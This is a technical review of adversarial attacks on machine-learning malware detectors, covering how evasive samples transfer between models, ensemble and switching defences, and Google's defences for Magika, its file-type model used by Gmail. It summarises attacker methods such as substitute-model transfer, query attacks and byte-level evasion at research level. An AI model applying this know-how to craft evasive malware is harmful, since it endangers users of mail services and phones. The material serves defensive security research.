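# Selecting and Scheduling an Ensemble of Malware Classifiers to Reduce the Transfer of Adversarial Attacks

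## Malware classifiers, evasion and transfer

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files malicious or benign. Antivirus products and mail services run such models alongside faster scanners that check for the signatures of known malware. An attacker can alter a malicious file until the classifier labels it benign, while keeping its harmful behavior. A file altered to fool one classifier often fools others too, which researchers call transferability. This lets an attacker develop malware against their own copy of a detector and then use it against the real one. Several research groups have tried to reduce transfer by using a set of dissimilar models and changing which one classifies files. How well this can work depends partly on how the classifiers represent programs.

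### From program to vector

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector small enough to run on an Android phone, and many later detectors use its representation of apps. The detector extracts eight kinds of strings from an app's code and manifest (the file in which an app declares what it needs) without running the app. These strings include the permissions the app requests, the network addresses it contains and its API calls, which are requests to the operating system for services such as sending a text message. The apps in the study contained about 545,000 different strings in total. Each app is represented as a vector with one position per string, set to 1 if the app contains that string and 0 otherwise.

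The classifier is a linear support vector machine. During training, it learns a weight for every string, positive if the string suggests malware and negative if it suggests a benign app. To label a new app, the detector adds up the weights of the strings found in it and compares the sum with a threshold. The example below uses five features. Its positive weights are ones that Arp and colleagues report for FakeInstaller, a group of apps that secretly send texts to premium-rate numbers. The negative weights and the threshold of 1 are illustrative.

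| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the function sendSMS | 1.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests the permission SEND_SMS | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Declares telephony hardware | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the address of a popular news site | −0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a component common in ordinary games | −0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | 2.53 | 0.83 |
| **Label** | | malware | benign |

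The altered app still sends the texts, and its vector still contains every suspicious feature. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trace the weakness to summing evidence. A linear model sums feature weights, and an ordinary neural network given zeros and ones does much the same in its first layer, so enough benign evidence can cancel the malicious evidence. Decision trees and random forests check features one at a time instead, so there is some reason to hope that padding designed to fool a neural network won't fool a tree.

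One defence is a monotone detector, whose malware score can never fall when an attacker adds features. Older monotone detectors lost considerable accuracy because they could not treat benign features as evidence that an app was safe. Herzog and colleagues cite a drop of about 13% in detection rate for one of them. Their own detector, MalSets, keeps the guarantee with state-of-the-art accuracy, and none of the five kinds of attack in their tests evaded it. This makes it a strong single-model alternative to defences that rely on many models, at least where attackers can only add features.

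### What an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier mislabel it. In this report, it is working malware that the detector labels benign. The idea is older than deep learning, and researchers were using it to evade spam filters in 2004. Research grew rapidly from 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such inputs. Much of the later work concerned images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see.

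Malware can't be altered in tiny steps the way an image can. An API call is either in the program or absent from it, and Rashid and Such (2022) point out in *StratDef* that nobody can change a call by 0.001. It also matters less whether a change is visible, because people judge whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, whereas a program either does something malicious or doesn't. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as valid an attack as one with ten, provided it still works as malware. So the attacker can make larger changes than with images but is much more restricted in what kinds of change are possible.

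An attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 by adding code that never runs. Turning a 1 into a 0 is harder, because the attacker must remove something the malware may need or disguise it so that the detector no longer recognises it. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) therefore allowed only additions in their study of Windows programs, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. With three features, malware at [1,0,0] can reach four vectors, including its own, while malware at [0,1,1] can reach only two. In general, a program with *k* of *m* features present can reach 2^(*m*−*k*) vectors. Their *m* was 22,761, so the rule still leaves far too many vectors for a defender to list.

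Attackers have more freedom to change features on Android than on Windows. Rashid and Such set rules for each of DREBIN's eight kinds of feature. Their attackers could add requested permissions but not remove them, and could add or remove network addresses and component names. They could not change the permissions the code actually uses, because those follow from other features. Addresses and component names accounted for 96% of the changes in the adversarial examples they generated. Rashid and Such attribute the weaker attacks on their Windows data to the ban on removing features there, so a defence's good score on Windows may be partly due to the rules of the test.

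The work above concerns edits to a vector, but an attacker has to deliver a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space of real programs. The mapping from programs to vectors cannot be reversed, because different programs can share a vector and some vectors match no working program. An altered file has to meet four conditions: the attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must keep its behaviour, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. Code inserted to add one feature also tends to add others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

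These conditions are demanding, but attackers can meet them. Working with 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced altered apps that evaded DREBIN and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took minutes to produce.

Testing a defence on feature vectors instead of real files can make it look weaker or stronger than it is. Unrestricted changes to a vector overstate the attacker's power, because some of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any working program. But a defence trained on such changes may also fail to stop real attacks. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Android classifiers retrained on vector-level attacks did much worse against attacks on real apps, and sometimes gained no protection. Rashid and Such work with vectors. They reverse every forbidden change and check that the result still fools the model it was built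 on, but they do not rebuild the apps and run them.

### What the attacker knows, and why a copy is enough

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For malware, the usual grey-box attacker has the detector's training data and knows which features it extracts, but has not seen the models.

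Evasion is easiest when the attacker has white-box access to the model. Nasr and colleagues note that keeping the model secret still leaves two kinds of attack possible. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits a sample to the real detector and uses each answer to decide how to alter the sample next. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses white-box access to it to build adversarial examples, and sends those examples to the real detector.

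Query attacks have become strong. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a system that alters Android malware using only the detector's labels. Its attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors. But a query attack has to query the detector repeatedly, and a defender can watch for that or limit the number of queries. A grey-box attacker who trains a substitute on the detector's own training data needs no queries before the attack begins. A black-box attacker needs some to collect labels for training the substitute, but can then develop the attack on the substitute, where the defender can't observe it.

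Transfer therefore removes much of the protection gained by keeping a model secret, because an attacker can prepare samples against a rough copy. Transfer also matters because defenders distribute identical detectors. Arp and colleagues train one model on a central machine and send the same 280-kilobyte file to every phone. A sample that evades the detector on one phone evades it on all of them, so the attacker can prepare it once and use it against every victim.

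The usual measure of an attack's success is the evasion rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector labels benign. Studies use different denominators, so their rates are not directly comparable. Al-Dujaili and colleagues divide by all the malicious files in their test set, so even unaltered malware "evades" their basic model 8.1% of the time. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, count only examples that have already fooled the substitute models.

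### Three decisions for the defender

The "moving target defence", a long-standing idea in network security, keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker learns becomes outdated. Rashid and Such (2022) adapt its three design questions: what to move, how to move it and when. For a malware detector, these become which models to hold, how to use them on a given file and when to change them. A plainer name for the result is "switching defence".

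The models available at a given time form the pool. They can belong to different model families (neural networks, decision trees, random forests, support vector machines) or to one family with different training. Many pools include adversarially trained models, whose training data includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. In experiments by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the strongest attacks got 99.7% of the malicious test files past an ordinary neural network. After adversarial training with randomised examples, four of the five attacks succeeded on at most 7% of the files, though one built on a different principle still reached 35%. The false positive rate, the share of benign files wrongly labelled as malware, rose from 8.2% to 11.8%.

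How to use the pool is a separate matter. The defender can rely on one model, let all of them judge every file and combine their answers, or pick one model for each file. The combined version is a voting ensemble. Under majority voting the label with the most votes wins. Under veto voting a single "malware" vote is enough to condemn the file. With five models, a sample must fool three to get past a majority and all five to get past a veto, so the veto looks much the safer rule. (If every adversarial example transferred perfectly, neither rule would add anything.)

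Veto voting raises more false alarms than majority voting. Suppose each of five models wrongly flags 1% of benign files and their mistakes are independent. Majority voting then flags about 0.001% of benign files, and veto voting flags 4.9%. Models trained on the same data make some of the same mistakes, which narrows the difference, but veto voting still flags more benign files. Rashid and Such measured false positive rates as high as 25% for veto voting on the DREBIN data and dropped it from their main comparison.

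A false positive rate of 25% would make a detector unusable, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones. DREBIN caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, which Arp and colleagues thought acceptable for a phone. The average American smartphone held 41 apps in 2012, so roughly one phone in three would show a false alarm. At 25%, the detector would wrongly flag about ten apps on the same phone. For a mail service, even 1% is high. If 1,000 of a million attachments are malicious, a detector with DREBIN's rates catches 940 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones. Any claim that a defence resists evasion should include its false positive rate, because a detector could prevent all evasion by labelling every file as malware.

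Picking one model per file avoids combining errors in this way and takes less computation than running every model. The defender needs a schedule for choosing the model, often a set of probabilities from which the system draws afresh for every file. Rashid and Such's StratDef does this, defining "when to move" as every prediction. Other systems keep their answers stable for a while and then replace the models, for instance after a set number of queries. A pool is fixed if the defender never replaces its models, and refreshed if new models take over. The distinction matters because a patient attacker can keep studying a fixed pool, however unpredictably the defender draws from it.

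### The test data and their age

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from three collections. DREBIN, which shares its name with the detector, holds 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps that Arp and colleagues gathered between August 2010 and October 2012. SLEIPNIR, the Windows collection of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, dates from before 2018 and covers 19,696 benign and about 35,000 malicious programs. It represents each program by the API calls it contains. AndroZoo is a growing archive of Android apps that dates to 2016, according to Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues in *AndroZoo*. Its website gives a total of more than 27 million files, but Rashid and Such's 2023 tests used about 150,000 apps from January 2017 to December 2018.

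The data's age is a limitation. Herzog and colleagues found that in a newer set of Google Play apps, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Rashid and Such also split their data at random instead of by date, and train and test on equal numbers of benign and malicious files. Their results are better evidence of how defences compare under the same conditions than of how often those defences would fail on a phone or mail server today.

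## How well attacks transfer between malware detectors

Using several models reduces transfer only if adversarial examples made against one of them often fail against the others. How often they fail depends on the models, the features they use and the kind of attack. Researchers first measured this broadly on images of handwritten digits. Studies of malware came later, and their results vary widely, largely because they tested different things.

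### Transfer within and across model families

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared neural networks, support vector machines, decision trees, logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the training images most like it. To measure transfer within each type, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 digit images and tried each model's adversarial examples on the other four. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. The other three types were more resistant.

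Transfer across families depended heavily on the target model. The decision tree mislabelled between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on which model they were made against, while the neural network mislabelled between 1% and 38%. A majority vote of all five models still mislabelled 44% of the examples made against the logistic regression model alone.

These rates don't apply directly to malware, which an attacker can't alter in tiny steps. Voting may also be a weaker defense for malware. Two models fooled by the same digit can give different wrong answers and split the vote, but malware detectors fooled by the same file all give the same wrong answer, so their votes add up.

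### Why models share weaknesses

A model's decision boundary separates inputs that it labels differently. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from a typical input to either one. A change slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool one model will therefore usually fool the other.

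Adversarial training didn't move the decision boundary far enough to prevent attacks from transferring. In tests on digits, it doubled the gap between two neural networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. An attacker needed a change of about 1.64 to cross the first boundary, so a change of about 2.27 was enough to cross both, and the attack allowed changes of up to 5.

Tramèr and colleagues also altered the DREBIN apps without tailoring the change to any model. They moved each app's features in the direction that separates the average malicious app from the average benign one. Altering fewer than 10 of 1,000 features cut accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. (Half the apps were malicious, so guessing would score 50%.) This suggests that much of the shared weakness comes from the data. If certain features are common in benign apps and rare in malware,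 most models that classify accurately will learn to rely on them. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who similarly attribute transfer to different models learning the same "non-robust" features, which predict the label well but are easy to alter.

Attacks do not always transfer, though. Tramèr and colleagues altered the digit images by adding a pattern that a linear model could not use but a more complex model relied on. Both models remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Two models that use entirely separate features should also resist each other's adversarial examples. But Tramèr and colleagues expect examples made against a model that uses all the features to fool both, so splitting features among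 the models in a pool offers limited protection.

### Three quantities that affect transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) relates transfer to three measurable quantities. All three involve a model's loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. An attacker tries to raise the loss on a malware sample until the model labels it benign. The gradient of the loss has one number per feature, which is how fast the loss rises as that feature increases.

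One quantity is the size of the target's gradient. The larger it is, the more damage a change of a given size can do, whichever substitute the attacker used. Another is the alignment between the substitute's gradient *ĝ* and the target's gradient *g*, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

*R* = (*ĝ* · *g*) / (‖*ĝ*‖ ‖*g*‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars stand for a list's length as a vector. *R* is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When *R* is negative, a change that raises the substitute's loss lowers the target's.

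For a small change of size *ε*, an attack made directly on the target raises the target's loss by about *ε*‖*g*‖. An attack made on the substitute raises the target's loss *R* times as much. The table shows the effect on four possible targets when the substitute's gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the attacker makes a change of size 1.

| Target | Gradient | Gradient size | Alignment *R* | Rise in loss, direct attack | Rise in loss, transfer attack |
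|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 0.96 | 5 | 4.8 |
| B | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0.48 | 5 | 2.4 |
| C | (0, 6, 8) | 10 | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 |
| D | (4, −3, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The transfer attack harms targets A and C equally, even though C is much less similar to the substitute, because C's gradient is twice as large. A defender may therefore gain nothing by making models less similar if this also makes them more sensitive.

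The remaining quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes when the attacker retrains the substitute on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the adversarial example probably depends on the particular sample used to train the substitute and is less likely to work against another detector.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on DREBIN, using 5,000 features and 1,000 malicious apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each app but could not remove any. Each detector had a false positive rate of 0.5%. For most model families, they compared a simpler version with a more complex one by varying the strength of regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. The simpler models were harder to evade. They also made better substitutes, because their losses were more stable and their gradients aligned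 better, on average, with those of other models.

Random forests were much more robust on DREBIN than on digits, where small changes made against most other models fooled them. On DREBIN, an attack that alters only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree. The poor results of decision trees on digits are therefore no reason to leave tree-based models out of a pool of malware detectors.

### What this implies for choosing models

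A defender should prefer the simpler models in each family, as long as they still detect malware well, and should avoid pairs with closely aligned gradients. Checking alignment takes little compute because it doesn't require simulating an attack. Some voting ensembles are also trained to keep the alignment between their members low. However, decision trees and random forests have no usable gradients, and gradient sizes are comparable only within a family. A defender has to run attacks on both a forest and a neural network to compare them.

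The attacker also chooses the substitute model, so low alignment among the defender's own models doesn't guarantee low alignment with the attacker's. In the digit tests, simple substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. Keeping the type of model secret still helps somewhat, since Nasr and colleagues found that attacks transferred notably less when the deployed model's architecture differed from that of the public version.

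### Detectors that read files differently

The models in these DREBIN experiments all use the same features. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead alters real Windows programs and tests them on three detectors that represent files differently. The detectors are MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes; a random forest that uses summary statistics of the file; and ssdeep, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known malware.

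The files altered to fool MalConv cut its detection rate from 80% to 38%. The forest's rate fell only from 77% to 74%, and ssdeep's from 100% to 97%. Attacks aimed at the forest left MalConv's rate unchanged. Attacks transferred much less than in the digit experiments, which suggests that varying how detectors represent files may reduce transfer more than varying the learning method alone.

The result probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The alteration tool stopped as soon as a file fooled its target, and Demontis and colleagues note that examples that fool a substitute with high confidence transfer better. The ssdeep result also makes that detector look better than it is, because ssdeep's database held fingerprints of the same files that Salman and colleagues altered.

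When the three detectors were combined, reducing evasion again meant more false alarms. On a smaller set of files, a majority vote caught 94% of the original malware but only 76% of the versions altered to evade MalConv. Veto voting caught 99% of the altered versions but also flagged 40% of unaltered benign files.

A larger benchmark shows that a pool may gain little variety from variants of one model. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 Windows detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they caught altered malware. Twenty-four of them were too slow to attack directly, so their scores reflect only files altered to fool other detectors. Each of these 24 is built around one of four neural networks and classifies a file by voting over many fragments or randomly altered copies of it. Their scores depended far more on the network than on the voting procedure. The six built around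 BBDnn scored between 0.45 and 0.62, while the 18 built around the other three networks scored between 0.04 and 0.19, although nearly all of the 18 classified unaltered files well.

### One-step and iterative attacks

The kind of attack also affects transfer. A one-step attack calculates the direction of change that most raises the substitute's loss, then moves the features once in that direction. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each. Iterative attacks are usually stronger against the substitute, so one might expect them to transfer better too.

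Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, where the one-step attack did better than the iterative attack at all eight sizes of change. Its peak success rate against the target was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for the iterative attack. The target was a random forest that labelled 88% of the test programs correctly, and the substitute was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs, with an accuracy of 74%. Both used 30 summary features of Windows programs.

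Alevcan and colleagues also report a transferability score, which divides an attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the substitute. It peaked at 0.80 for the one-step attack and 0.69 for the iterative one. The two rates can come from different examples, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the examples that fooled the substitute also fooled the forest. If 66 of 100 examples fool the substitute and 53 fool the forest, anywhere from 19 to 53 fool both. The success rates also count any wrong label, on benign programs as well as malware, so they include mistakes the forest would have made without an attack, and it mislabelled about 12% of the unaltered programs.

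Their explanation is that iterative attacks fit the substitute too closely, so the changes work less well on other models. If that fully explained the difference, the iterative attack should have fooled the substitute more often than the one-step attack did. But dividing the published success rates by the published scores gives a success rate on the substitute of about 66% for both attacks, at every size of change. A simpler possible explanation is that the iterative attack's changes were 21% smaller overall, even though both attacks had the same limit per feature.

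Alevcan and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and they altered feature vectors without turning them back into working programs. Their results are a good reason to test defences against simple attacks as well as elaborate ones, but weak evidence that simple attacks generally transfer better.

### Transferring a method instead of a sample

The attacks described so far all transfer finished samples. McFadden and colleagues' attack system, REPLICANT, can also transfer a policy, which is a learned rule for choosing the next change to an app and deciding when to try the result on the target detector. REPLICANT trains the policy on the substitute, then allows it up to 20 queries per app to the target detector.

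McFadden and colleagues tested both approaches with seven types of Android detector, three feature representations and two training years. That gives 42 possible substitutes and 42 possible targets, or 1,764 pairs. Substitutes and targets from the same training year were trained on separate data. The evasion rates below are calculated only on malware that every detector using the same representation caught before it was altered.

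| Difference between substitute and target | Evasion rate, finished samples | Evasion rate, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature representation | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Training on different data from the same year alone stopped about 40% of finished samples. Changing the type of model stopped another 15% or so, but also changing the representation and training year added only about three percentage points. Retraining on data from a different year made no difference by itself, which is discouraging for defenders who hope to weaken transfer by refreshing the training data.

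Results for individual targets varied widely around these averages. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, was the hardest to evade. When all three properties differed, only 4.2% of finished samples evaded it, but the policy still succeeded 41.1% of the time.

The policy has two advantages over finished samples. It has learned which changes tend to make malware look benign, and this still helps when the target's decision boundary is different. It can also keep altering a sample after the target rejects it, whereas a finished sample gets only one attempt. Across all 1,764 pairs, finished samples evaded detection 43.3% of the time. An attacker who chose changes at random, with the same 20 queries as the policy, reached 59.4%, and the learned policy reached 78.8%. This rough comparison suggests that the chance to try again accounts for a large part of the policy's lead.

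The feature representation affects the policy's success because a detector can respond only to changes in the features it uses. The smallest representation had 379 features and the largest nearly 12,000, so many changes that would affect one detector had no effect on another. The policy's evasion rate rose from 70% on malware from the training year to 95% on malware from three years later, so some of its success reflects outdated detectors. McFadden and colleagues made the changes realistic by calculating how real code fragments would alter each app's features, but they measured evasion on the resulting feature vectors.

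A defence can therefore greatly reduce the transfer of finished samples and still fail against an attacker who transfers a method. Suppose a pool is varied enough that each altered sample has a 10% chance of evading it. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that rejects one version of an app will often reject the next, but a low evasion rate for single samples is still weak evidence that the pool can withstand repeated attempts. To stop those, the defender also has to limit queries or recognise them, which is possible on a mail server but much harder when the detector runs on a phone the attacker owns.

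## Gmail's file-type classifier: deploying a different model from the public one

If attackers can download the model a defender uses, the simplest remedy is to deploy a different model that does the same job. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of several ways to do this for Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies file types and helps Gmail decide how to scan attachments. Gmail had already deployed the defence that performed best in the tests.

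### Why a wrong file type can let malware through

Gmail first checks an attachment for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Magika and some simpler tools identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. These scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the model sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that Gmail would otherwise not have scanned.

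Magika only identifies a file's type, but its mistakes can still let malware through. If it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that looks for the wrong kind of malware. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which Nasr and colleagues consider much harder than fooling Magika.

Magika is a small neural network. The version in the study reads 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and distinguishes 113 file types with about 99% accuracy. Fratantonio and colleagues published the trained model and warned that attackers might be able to fool it. Gmail was using the same weights, so anyone could download the production model and carry out a white-box attack without needing a substitute model.

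### Attacking the public model

The attack uses the model's gradients to find the bytes that most affect its output, then changes a few of them. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type, and counted an attack as successful if Magika gave the wrong type. When the attack could change any byte, even if this broke the file, five changes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files.

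A real attacker has to keep the file working, so Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, and always succeeded with no limit on the number of bytes. The 13-byte result is the study's headline figure, but it covers only these seven formats, not all 113 types.

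These success rates don't show how much malware would get past Gmail. Few of the 1,130 files are likely to be malware, because Fratantonio and colleagues used files from the scanning service VirusTotal only if no antivirus engine had flagged them. A misclassified file might also still reach the right scanner, such as an Office scanner for a Word document mistaken for a spreadsheet.

With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues got one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They also had to fool Gmail's simpler file-type tools and remove the file's extension, because Gmail blocks or routes some files by extension alone. A victim may be less likely to open a file with no extension, so the test is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it would often work.

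### A new random seed or a new architecture

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training files. A number called the seed determines these choices, so retraining with a new seed produces a model with different weights but similar accuracy. This is an easy way to make the production model differ from the public one.

Deploying a different model from the public one helped against an attacker with a single substitute model. With ten bytes changed, adversarial examples made on a model trained with one seed fooled a model trained with another seed 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack.

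The protection largely disappeared when the attacker trained more substitutes. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files from the same public sources Google had used, trained many models with different seeds, and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became almost as effective as a direct attack on the target.

Changing the architecture reduced transfer further when the attacker had only the public model. To counter this, the attacker trained substitutes with different numbers of layers and different filter sizes, keeping only designs that were at least 95% accurate. Transfer rose again as the attacker used more substitutes and varied them more. Nasr and colleagues note that even this doesn't guarantee success against a defender with much more computing power.

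In both cases, the defender chooses one model from a large set of similar models, and the attacker can sample from the same set. The attacker doesn't need to find the defender's exact model, because changes that fool many of the other models will probably fool the defender's too.

### Changing which bytes the model reads

A defender can also keep secret part of the preprocessing that turns a file into the model's input. Nasr and colleagues moved each of Magika's three slices by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, while keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. The attacker knew the method but not the positions, and changing a byte that the target doesn't read has no effect on its output.

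Attacks built on a single substitute transferred considerably less often. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions, the success rate rose above 90%. One likely reason is that slices a few bytes apart contain nearly the same data, so the attacker only needs substitutes whose slices roughly match the target's.

An attacker who could query the target needed less computing power. The attacker sent files with shifted content, used the target's classifications to narrow down the likely positions, and trained substitutes only for those. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that a single unknown preprocessing step in front of a classifier can make query attacks up to seven times less effective. But keeping a detail secret gives only temporary protection if an attacker can work it out from a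 limited number of answers.

### Training against transfer

The next two defences change how the models are trained. The first, adversarial training, trains the private model on adversarial examples made against the public one. This worked against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did, but attacks that changed more succeeded almost every time. Training on ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. Gmail's scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, so even a loss of two percentage points could affect billions of them.

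A similar approach did better on images. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained a private model to resist attacks from public ones. It classified 62% of ImageNet photographs correctly under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best model with conventional adversarial training, and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered ones. However, this defence is designed to stop attackers who rely on publicly available models. Nasr and colleagues point out that a determined attacker could apply the defender's adversarial training to their own substitute models.

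The other defence changes the public model instead. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that keep a large model private but publish a smaller version for phones. Access to the smaller version made the large model up to 100 times more vulnerable, and the effect was stronger the more similar the two were. Their remedy, similarity unpairing, trains the public model a little further to minimise

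classification loss + *λR*

where *R* is the alignment between the two models' gradients, as defined in the previous section, and *λ* sets how much weight it gets. The public model stays accurate, but its gradients become a poor guide to the private model's.

Nasr and colleagues found that unpairing reduced transfer from the public model without much effect on that model's accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the defence could use the same training to create more variants of the public model. Attacks that fooled all the variants again transferred well, with far fewer changed bytes. Unpairing also doesn't stop attackers from using copies of an earlier model that they have already downloaded.

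### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted combines secret preprocessing with the aim of making the two models' inputs dissimilar. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encryption. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes and puts each block through several rounds of substitution, rearrangement and mixing, all controlled by a secret key. The defended classifier works as follows:

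1. It takes 1,536 bytes from the file, as before.
2. It divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. It scrambles each block with one round of AES, using the same secret key for every block.
4. A neural network identifies the file type from the scrambled bytes. Its training files were scrambled with the same key.

The network can still learn because the scrambling is consistent. If many PDFs have the same 16 bytes in the same block, the scrambled versions of that block will also match. An attacker without the key can train a substitute model with a different key, but the same change to a file will then be scrambled differently for the substitute and the target. There are also far more possible keys than an attacker could try.

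In standard AES, changing one byte of a block alters four of its bytes after one full round and all 16 after two. More rounds would therefore hide more from the attacker, but also make the network's inputs for similar files less alike. Nasr and colleagues found that one round did little harm to accuracy, but that accuracy fell significantly as they added more. They also tried linking the blocks, so that each affected the next, but this reduced accuracy too much. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

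One round of AES, which normally uses at least ten, would be far too weak to keep a message secret. But an attacker trying to read an encrypted message can see the scrambled bytes, while Gmail's attackers can see at most how the system treats a file.

Researchers had already used secret keys to defend against the transfer of adversarial attacks. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes image classifiers whose internal signals must stay within ranges set by a key, so that an adversarial example made on a network with a different key is flagged. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a classifier that uses a key to transform each image before classifying it. The classifier remained robust in tests against attackers who guessed at keys.

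To test the AES defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with different keys, seeds and samples of data, then made adversarial examples that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, these examples fooled the defended model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

### Raising the attacker's cost

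Nasr and colleagues aimed to make sure that Magika is no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They don't claim to have made it fully robust, since nobody has found a complete defence against adversarial examples in more than a decade of research. Their aim is sensible because an attacker will usually choose the easiest way in, so making Magika much harder to fool than the other components would add little protection.

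The time needed to train substitute models gives a rough idea of how much protection the defence offers. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one computer with a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, the same computer would need nearly ten years to train 512 substitutes and about 77 years to train 4,096. An attacker could finish much sooner by renting many computers and stopping each training run early, since Magika became very accurate early in training. The effort might still deter a small criminal group, but probably not a government.

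A real attacker isn't limited to changing 50 bytes, so the 50-byte result is less reassuring than it sounds. Nasr and colleagues found that in most common formats an attacker can control at least 2,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file. That includes at least 464 of the 512 bytes that Magika reads from the beginning. They acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, and that attacks on the defended model can succeed when they change many bytes.

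The final test also used fewer substitutes than the test of hidden slice positions, where the attacker had up to 4,096 and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Keys should be much harder to approximate than positions, so more substitutes may not have helped. But using the same number of substitutes in both tests would have made the comparison fairer.

Query attacks are a more serious limitation. Nasr and colleagues report that attackers had more success when they could attack the defended model directly than when they relied on transfer. McFadden and colleagues found that combining transfer and query attacks takes few queries. Against Android detectors, their system averaged 3.6 queries per sample when the substitute differed from the target only in its training data, and 7.4 across all combinations. Attackers can learn something about Gmail's scanning by sending files to their own accounts,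 so limiting attacks to a 20% success rate gives little protection if they can find out which files get through before sending them to victims.

Queries carry risks for the attacker, however. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer, 2023) argues that the total number of queries is a poor measure of those risks, because each query that the defender recognises as malicious can trigger further security checks.

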